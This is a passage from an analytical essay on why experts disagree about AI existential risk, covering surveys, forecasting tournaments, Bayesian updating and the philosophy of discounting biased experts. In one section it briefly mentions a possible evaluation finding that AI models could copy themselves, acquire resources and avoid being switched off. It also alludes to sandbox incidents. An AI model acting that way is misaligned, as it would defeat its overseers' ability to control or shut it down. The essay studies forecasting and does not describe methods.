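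*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether experts' knowledge of AI safety helps explain their disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Participants rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who rated themselves more familiar with this idea were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

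The differences between professions were much larger. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

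AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. They are too few and too closely connected to represent their profession.

These few people may also be responsible for much of the link between familiarity and concern. If a share *p* of a sample differs from the rest by *d*₁ standard deviations on one measure and *d*₂ on another, that difference alone produces a correlation of

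*p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂

Safety researchers were about 1.4 standard deviations less inclined than everyone else to say that people overstate the risks. If seven of the 111 people were safety researchers, and they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the rest, the correlation between familiarity and saying that people overstate the risks would be about −0.12 even if familiarity made no difference among the other 104. That is more than half the correlation Field found.

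Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The reverse is also plausible, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In a small test of his explanation, Field randomly assigned survey participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because participants read only one short passage, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Field also recorded participants' years of experience in machine learning but did not report whether experience was related to concern.

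An even larger gap separates ordinary AI researchers from leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, polled attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 had a median of 25%, a mean of 34% and a minimum of 5%. Answers to the closest ESPAI question, about such a catastrophe from AI within 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

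| Groups compared | Median risk in each |
|---|---|
| Academia and industry | 5% and 5% |
| Thought little about the issue and thought a lot | 5% and 9% |
| Educated in Europe or North America and in Asia | 5% and 10% |
| ESPAI authors and safety leaders | 5% and 25% |

The last comparison is less exact than the others. The summit's question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, although several people's comments show they were thinking mainly of AI. The two surveys were also taken more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. Some respondents said they would count a future run by AI as disempowerment only if it ignored human values, while others may have used a broader definition.

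How participants were selected probably matters more than any of this. People rarely become leaders in preventing extinction unless they think it is fairly likely. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their existing views and had recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about extinction but replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, we can't infer from the 25% what a typical AI researcher would conclude after studying the subject for years.

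Timelines explained little of the disagreement within this group either. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, and estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

The summit's participants were leaders in their own field, so many were presumably well established. Researchers with 20 years in AI are also senior, and their median answer to a similar question was below 5%. These two groups disagree with each other far more than junior and senior AI researchers do, and giving senior experts less weight would reduce the influence of both groups.

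## How much do AI experts and forecasters change their minds?

Learning whether researchers change their minds requires asking the same people the same questions twice, because comparing junior and senior researchers at one moment can't show it. The few studies that have asked twice found that people revised their forecasts of AI progress modestly, and that months of debate about the danger of AI brought the two sides only slightly closer. Neither result proves that people are entrenched, because that depends on how far the evidence should have moved them.

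### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues polled new people and also wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, these 49 researchers as a group had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. Just over three years later, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2076, so the wait they expected had grown from 46 years to 57.

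With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant. The two dates describe the group as a whole, so individual researchers may still have changed their opinions a lot, in opposite directions.

Forecasts for some narrower tasks changed sharply over the same period. Respondents in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. Those in 2019, who were mostly different people, said 2034, possibly because language models had improved. This shift is compatible with an unchanged forecast for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. The date of HLMI depends on the hardest task, and progress in writing may be weak evidence of when machines will manage it.

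Researchers can check other forecasts of progress against what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on AI or other global risks and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments.

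By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
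| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Suppose a superforecaster had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that they were about 65 times as likely on the experts' view, so she should now favour that view by 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

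The experts may have done better on AI simply because they expected more change. Climate experts also expected more change than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate as a result. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Expecting little change works well on most questions, which may be why superforecasters did the same on AI.

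If they learned from this, they should have raised their expectations of AI since then, and a newer panel suggests that they have. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that collects monthly forecasts about AI from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each person gave a probability for each level, with the total adding up to 100%.

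Nine months later, 264 of the experts and superforecasters answered again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average level each group expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

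A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for instance from the importance of electricity to that of agriculture. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half without anyone arranging a debate between them.

About 74% of these panellists ended up within one point of their earlier forecast, but one point is a wide margin on this scale. A panellist could move 90 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 and still be within it.

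The larger changes are also hard to interpret. 15% of people moved up by more than one point, and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of those who moved down may have had good reasons, but others probably just read the scale differently the second time. If careless answers are as likely to go up as down, most of the large rises could be noise too.

The panel may still have been too cautious. In the same survey, it forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes short of that forecast with nearly eight months left in the year.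 Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so this looks like a shared error that no reweighting of the panel would have removed.

LEAP's panellists answer a survey, whereas some forecasters have to revise their forecasts in public. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Coxon's former colleague at OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. The year in the title makes it an unusually easy public commitment to check. Yet Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their timelines later during 2025, then earlier again in the first months of 2026.

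Among well-known people who have published at least two comparable forecasts of human-level AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also changed their forecasts to later dates in 2025, while Benjamin Todd changed his to an earlier one. Everyone in this group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding to the same news, or partly to one another.

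So public commitment doesn't stop people from revising a date. We can't tell from this comparison how often it slows them down, because anyone who published one forecast and never returned to the subject is missing. A date can also change because the forecaster is answering a different question. These forecasters define human-level AI in different ways, and some have changed their definitions between forecasts. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were stating that their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

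Their method makes it easier to revise their views. They wrote down a detailed course of events, waited, and compared it with what happened. By mid-2026, events seemed to be moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Like the anagrams for Ebersole's participants, the scenario gave them a way to find out they were wrong. They also admitted that they might have unconsciously picked inputs for their forecasting model that confirmed what they already thought, and said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

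However, changing a forecast date is a fairly small concession, much smaller than giving up the belief that human-level AI is likely to be catastrophic. A forecaster can move the date back by two years and still hold that belief.

### Estimates of the danger

The XPT was an attempt to change people's minds about the danger itself. Participants first made private forecasts. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, before the organisers combined the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their estimates at every stage of the four-month tournament.

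Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. This gave people a reason to argue well, but not to admit that someone else had argued better. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts of extinction, so they also tried paying people for predicting what other participants would say.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results for AI in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The percentages below are estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

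| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but percentage points are a poor measure of how much people have changed their minds when probabilities are this small. The usual alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. In log-odds, the gap shrank by less than a fifth, from 2.54 to 2.09.

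The superforecasters' estimate also fell, which moved them away from the experts' original position, so all the convergence came from the experts.

Persuasion is one possible explanation for the large fall in the experts' estimate. Karger also mentions news during the tournament, when AI safety was getting more attention. He doesn't fully trust the statistical significance of the change, because participants had been talking to each other, so their forecasts were not independent. Dropout may also have contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the estimate could have fallen without anybody changing their mind.

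Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They think participants were probably looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note in support that the most worried participants' forecasts were extreme only for the distant future, and that these participants overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

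This evidence fits other explanations too. People who expect the danger to arrive in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024. People can also overestimate how many others share their opinion and still respond properly to evidence. Any explanation of why the worried participants held firm should also cover the superforecasters, who changed their minds even less and had underestimated AI progress by more.

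Participants gave more mundane explanations. One doubted that a slow comment thread suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another said he had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. He also found most people's notes hastily written. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster answered that these were just one philosopher's opinions. Participants would have had no reason to revise their forecasts if they learned nothing from such exchanges.

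Most of these excuses don't apply to a follow-up project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to look for the sources of their disagreement. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on it, and Karger believes that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. He gives their starting estimates of the risk by 2100 as 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. The project's summary gives 20% and 0.12%. If those are the final estimates, the two sides moved towards each other, but the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

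Forecasting accuracy has not settled who should change their mind either. When the institute compared the XPT participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, every correlation was close to zero, meaning that better forecasters were neither more nor less worried. This test is weak for AI because the 38 questions also covered hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Someone could understand AI very well and score badly on the rest.

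People who haven't yet formed a firm opinion change their minds much more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

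| How much people already knew of the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The more people knew about the subject, the less they changed their estimates. This could be a sign of entrenchment, but people with no attachment to their opinions would show the same pattern, since anyone who already knows the arguments has less to learn from hearing them. Before the event, people's estimates didn't depend noticeably on how familiar they were with the subject, so the self-described experts were not a group of sceptics refusing to listen. The view they kept was probably, in most cases, that the risk is high.

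The survey also missed small changes, because people chose from seven ranges, some 20 points wide. Someone who moved from 62% to 78% would have given the same answer twice. Ten experts are also too few to establish a difference. If they had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them did.

The newcomers' change in views needs as much caution, because a large revision can be as unjustified as a small one. They answered minutes after hearing a persuasive speaker, in a room full of people who had chosen to come, and nobody checked what they thought a month later.

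### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The best-known changes of mind about AI risk are those of Hinton and Bengio, who had spent decades developing neural networks before they began to warn about them. Both men's reputations rested heavily on the technology. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

LeCun has not joined them. In October 2026, he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies his words "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article he uses them about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the interview the same way. LeCun also called Amodei "deluded" and said warnings from AI company CEOs were frightening the public.

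These three men worked on the same technology, shared the Turing Award for it and are all very senior. Two changed their position and one did not. This refutes the claim that eminent scientists never change their minds, but not the claim that they do so less often than other people. If 20% of junior researchers but only 5% of senior ones had changed their minds about AI risk after ChatGPT, a field with 1,000 senior researchers would still have 50 who did. Two famous examples among those 50 could make it look as if senior researchers were no less likely than junior ones to change their minds.

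Stories about individuals also leave out most of the people we would need for the comparison. Newspapers have little reason to profile a professor who reconsidered AI risk in 2023 and concluded that it was about as small as he had thought, and even less reason to profile a graduate student who did the same. Adding Jordan to LeCun's side would make the count two against two, but we would know no more than before.

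Whether Bengio or LeCun handled the evidence better depends on how strong the evidence was. A sceptic can say that Bengio and Hinton overreacted to an impressive chatbot and LeCun did not. Hinton and Bengio are also now publicly committed to the opposite of their earlier view. That they gave up the earlier view doesn't show how they would respond to good evidence that the danger is small.

### Entrenched, or unmoved by weak evidence?

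LeCun's reaction to the summer's incidents illustrates the difficulty. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, which might be an excuse. But if he had always expected careless companies to have accidents like these, the accidents fit his view as well as they fit Bengio's, and he had no reason to revise it.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *C* be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and *E* some new event. A person's odds on *C* should change as follows:

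odds after = odds before × P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false)

When the event is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and nobody should revise their estimate. Two people who sincerely disagree about what the same event shows will judge the fraction differently, so they can revise by different amounts without either being entrenched.

Even when people agree on how strongly an event supports *C*, they can revise their estimates by very different amounts. Suppose the event is three times as likely if *C* is true as if it is false. After seeing it, someone who began at 50% should go to 75%, someone at 5% to about 14%, and a sceptic at 0.1% to about 0.3%. The sceptic has responded to the evidence as fully as the others, but the estimate has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

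Participants in the follow-up project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

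Those numbers also determine what they should think if it doesn't happen. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is the estimate after no such finding, then

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*

and *x* is about 0.09%. A sceptic who is fully prepared to multiply the estimate by ten therefore expects, 99 times out of 100, to reach 2030 having barely changed it. An observer who sees only the two estimates would have no way to tell this person from one whom nothing could persuade.

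Worried experts can have an equally good reason to barely change their estimates. Suppose an expert in 2022 estimated a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the period. Four years without a catastrophe should lower the remaining risk only to about 19%. Critics who expect this expert to be much less worried by now want a bigger change than the evidence supports.

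The project found little that would bring the two sides together soon. On average, participants expected the best of their questions to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One reason is that much of the disagreement was about timing, and events before 2030 can't do much to settle whether a disaster is more likely in this century or a later one. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of disaster within the next 1,000 years and the sceptics gave 30%, counting a wider set of disasters than extinction.

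Entrenchment is easier to see when people have said in advance what would change their minds. If METR announced a finding that the sceptics had said would change theirs, and they stayed at 0.1%, they would need a good explanation, perhaps that the test was much easier than they had imagined. The worried participants would need one too if they stayed at 20% after an event they had said would reassure them. It would be fair to ask either group whether they thought of the explanation before or after hearing the news.

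Another sign is a mismatch between a person's answers. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. An expert who gives both answers, considers only those two cases and thinks rapid progress 30% likely should have an overall estimate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

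If the next year's results persuade her that rapid progress is 50% likely, her estimate should rise to 6%, unless she has also learned something that makes rapid progress seem safer. If she leaves it at 4.4% without such a reason, she is revising too little by her own standards, regardless of whether Bengio or LeCun is right. Formal tests for under-updating need repeated forecasts of this kind. Even then, the mismatch wouldn't be enough to tell whether she was defending a position she had taken earlier or had forgotten to connect the two answers.

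## When is it reasonable to discount an opinion because of who holds it?

An old objection to giving an expert less weight for being entrenched, or for any other personal trait, is that it looks like an *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the argument. When Jordan says that no step in Hinton's reasoning towards superintelligence is credible, replying that Jordan is 70 doesn't make the steps more credible.

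An argument is equally good whoever makes it, but accepting testimony means taking someone's word. A survey respondent who puts the risk of extinction at 5% gives a number without reasons. Anyone who uses that number is relying on the respondent's judgement, so it is fair to ask how good that judgement is.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, how qualified people rate the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these are weak for AI risk. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, experts may agree because they copy one another, and colleagues' ratings barely predicted accuracy in Burgman's workshops. People may therefore be tempted to rely on evidence of bias, which critics can nearly always find.

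Facts about the speaker matter less once a reader can check the reasons. Suppose someone claims that ten years without a catastrophe would only slightly favour the sceptics. A reader can use Bayes' rule to confirm this for the earlier estimates of 10% and 0.1%. Learning afterwards that the claim came from a 27-year-old who had just resigned in public shouldn't change the reader's mind.

The source of an argument can matter a little even when the argument is sound. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how something irrelevant, such as self-interest, can make a person favour a conclusion and then bias their search for reasons to believe it. If there are four good arguments for a claim and six against it, a biased expert may present only the four. The listener could check all four, find them sound, and still be misled. The best remedy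 is to hear from someone who has looked for arguments against the claim.

Most people who follow the debate about AI can check only part of what they hear. They may be able to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a premise about how companies train AI systems is true. When they have to take a claim on trust, the speaker's reliability matters.

### What a fair discount needs

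People often dismiss an opinion by saying "you just believe that because" and naming a cause, such as the person's career. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives an example in which the cause is also a good reason. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. A career in AI could likewise lead someone to an opinion about AI risk by teaching them about the technology, but it could also do so by giving them something to defend. A critic has to show that the second happened.

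Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how a critic might discount an opinion because of who holds it. One tempting method is to reason that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since she is as clever and well informed as I am, she must be biased. This reasoning is circular and would let anyone dismiss every opponent.

Ballantyne finds a better method in an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct, because parents tend to overrate their own children. Ballantyne adds that this reason would fail if the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. So the critic needs evidence that a trait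 biases this kind of judgement and that the expert has the trait, and must also have looked properly for anything that might offset the bias.

Seniority is a poor reason to discount an opinion, because studies in several fields have found little connection between seniority and accuracy. Public commitment is a somewhat better reason, because experiments suggest that people revise an opinion less once they have recorded it. They may offset this tendency by checking their predictions against events, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did after publishing a scenario with specific dates.

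Ballantyne also describes a pilot flying so high that lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning without her noticing. The altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is left, but it gives her a reason to doubt her calculation of it. Philosophers call this **higher-order evidence**, meaning evidence about how well someone has assessed other evidence. An expert's public commitment is also higher-order evidence. It isn't direct evidence about AI, so it can be a reason to give the expert's opinion less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

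A fair discount also requires an estimate of how large the bias is. Suppose an unbiased expert would warn of danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should multiply a listener's odds by four. Now suppose that the expert has warned of danger for years, and that there is a probability *b* that they would repeat the warning whatever the evidence. The warning should then multiply the odds by

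[*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*)] / [*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)]

| Probability of repeating the warning regardless | Listener's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

A listener who knows only that an expert has some bias can't choose between 2.9 and 1.5, and nobody has measured how much public commitment biases AI researchers. Even in the last row, the warning is no evidence either way. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because the people warning about it are biased, or that it must be dangerous because company scientists deny it.

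Experts can adjust their opinions using evidence about their own reliability. A researcher who knows that people cling to opinions they have put on record might revise theirs a little further than feels natural. If they have, an outsider who discounts their opinion for the same reason corrects for the bias twice.

### The same rule for one's own side

Ballantyne warns that a charge of bias can "explode in our hands" if the trait also applies to us. A reader who discounts LeCun for defending a long-held position also has to discount Soares, because he co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any rule that gives Jordan's opinion less weight because of his age must discount Hinton's at least as much, because Hinton is older.

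People are bad at applying such rules evenly. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to notice bias in others more than in oneself. We judge others by their behaviour but judge ourselves by looking into our own minds, where biased reasoning feels just like good reasoning. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than students who agreed with the decision did.

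Effort and expertise don't reliably correct bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgement, but people who try hard to do this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Asking a distinguished researcher to identify which experts are biased would therefore be a poor solution.

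Ballantyne looks to recusal, in which journal editors and others with a possible bias let somebody else decide. The organisers of an expert poll could similarly write the rule for discounting before seeing whom it affects, and ask people who haven't seen the risk estimates to classify each expert's career and public statements.

If sceptics turned out to have made many more public commitments than people who warn of AI risk, even a fair rule would reduce the sceptics' influence more. But choosing the trait in order to get that result would be unfair.

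Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a listener should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is often our situation. If the listener has equal reason to suspect every expert, halving all their weights leaves the average opinion unchanged, so the listener should instead be less confident in that average.

### Who chooses to speak out

Experts choose whether to take a public position, and those with the best evidence may be the most willing to do so. A public commitment could therefore both indicate that an expert is well informed and make them less willing to change their mind.

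Suppose 20 of 100 experts have good evidence on a question and are right 80% of the time, while the other 80 are right 60% of the time. If 12 of the well-informed experts speak out but only 8 of the others do, those who speak out are right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for those who stay quiet.

New evidence then arrives. Half of the silent experts who were wrong correct themselves, but only a quarter of the outspoken ones do. To keep the example simple, nobody who was right changes their mind.

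| Share who are right | Spoke out | Kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 72% | 62% |
| After one round of new evidence | 79% | 81% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 91% |

In this example, the outspoken experts deserve more weight at first and less later, although their stubbornness doesn't change. So the case for a discount depends on how much evidence has arrived since they took their position. Coxon's public warning was only three months old in December 2026. There is more reason to be suspicious when someone announced a position, on either side, before ChatGPT and has defended it ever since.

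People may speak out because they are naturally confident, in which case the outspoken group would have no advantage to begin with. Among the experts Tetlock studied, overconfidence rose with media prominence, which gives some reason to suspect this.

Journalists also choose whom the public hears. In an article for Project Syndicate, Tetlock reports the sceptical view that the mass media care less about reasoned debate than about catering to popular prejudices. Ballantyne compares a similar problem to a trial. A juror who knows that a lawyer will search for experts who support the client may discount their testimony without thinking that any of them is biased. If a newspaper wants a frightening or dismissive quotation, the experts it quotes may be fair-minded but unrepresentative of the field. Surveying the whole field would correct this better than discounting the people quoted.

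### Opinions that cost something

Experts sometimes take positions that their past gave them reason to avoid, as Hinton and Bengio did when they began to warn about a technology they had helped create.

The earlier example shows why such a statement may deserve more weight. Suppose an expert has spent years saying that AI is safe, and there is a 50% chance that they would say so whatever the evidence. If they say it again, a listener should multiply the odds that AI is safe by only 1.5. But if they warn of danger, they must be responding to the evidence, because they aren't repeating their old position. The listener should then multiply the odds of danger by the full factor of four.

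A sceptic's warning could count for even more if stubborn people need stronger evidence to change their minds. Suppose there are two independent clues, each of which points to danger 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. A stubborn sceptic gives a warning only if both clues point to danger. That happens 64% of the time if the danger is real and 4% if it isn't, so the warning should multiply a listener's odds of danger by 16. If the sceptic keeps saying AI is safe, those odds should fall by a factor of only about 2.7.

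The same reasoning would give extra weight to a veteran campaigner against AI who announced that the danger was small. In both cases, the reasoning holds only if the change came from evidence about the danger. People who change sides may gain attention and new allies, or may be overreacting to a single surprise. And if ChatGPT prompted several experts to change their minds, those changes aren't independent evidence.

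Coxon's unvested shares are a different kind of cost because they bear only on his sincerity. If someone discounted his opinion because they doubted he was sincere, the shares can justify removing that discount, but they can't justify giving his opinion extra weight.

Whether a statement could harm the speaker's career or friendships depends on where they work and who their friends are. Someone at an organisation that campaigns about AI risk can warn of extinction with little personal risk, but dismissing the danger might end their career. A professor whose colleagues all think the fear is silly is in the opposite position. Treating every warning as brave and every denial as self-interested would break the rule about equal application.

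### Why science needs stubborn people

There is also an argument for valuing stubborn experts. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines an experiment in 1787 that reduced the evidential support for the phlogiston theory from 51% to 49% and raised the support for Lavoisier's chemistry from 49% to 51%. If every chemist had rationally switched as soon as they heard, nobody would have been left to explore a theory that was still almost as likely to be true. Kitcher thinks it was probably unreasonable for Joseph Priestley to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but good for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance. He thinks similarly of Alexander du Toit, who continued to develop Wegener's theory of continental drift when most geologists had rejected it.

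Kitcher illustrates the point with chemists trying to discover the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, at most one of which will work. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. If *N* chemists are available, the number who should use the first method is

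(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

With *k* at 0.05, *p*₁ at 50% and *p*₂ at 30%, 100 chemists who all choose the better method have about a 50% chance of finding the structure. The best division puts 55 on the better method and 45 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 74%.

Selfish motives can produce nearly the same result. Suppose each chemist wants to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. Some will choose the worse method because it has fewer competitors. With these numbers, 66 chemists end up using the better method and 34 the worse one, and the chance of success is 73%. Kitcher suggests that perseverance and personal investment in a theory can sometimes help in the same way.

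The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion in 2010, using the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the study used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005. Researchers who were more stubborn might have found the mistake sooner.

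In Zollman's computer model, scientists repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better to them, then learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees every result, a few misleading ones can make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Giving scientists extreme initial beliefs helps prevent this, and so does limiting how many of each other's results they see. But when Zollman combined the two, the scientists never came to agree, so extreme beliefs helped only if the scientists eventually gave them up.

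*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines these results and finds that the benefit of limiting communication depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model. The benefit of temporary disagreement is more robust. Zollman's 2025 review describes the relationship between networks and belief as quite complex, so the model is a weak guide to any real field. Still, the debate about AI risk may have both features that kept the scientists in his model divided. Some people on each side began with extreme estimates, and many talk mostly to people who agree with them.

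The case for stubborn researchers is about what people should work on, whereas a poll measures what they believe. Kitcher's 100 chemists could divide their work between the two methods while all agreeing that the second had a 30% chance of success. Similarly, a researcher may work on preventing an AI catastrophe because it would be so terrible, without thinking it likely. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone who works on AI safety thinks the risk is high.

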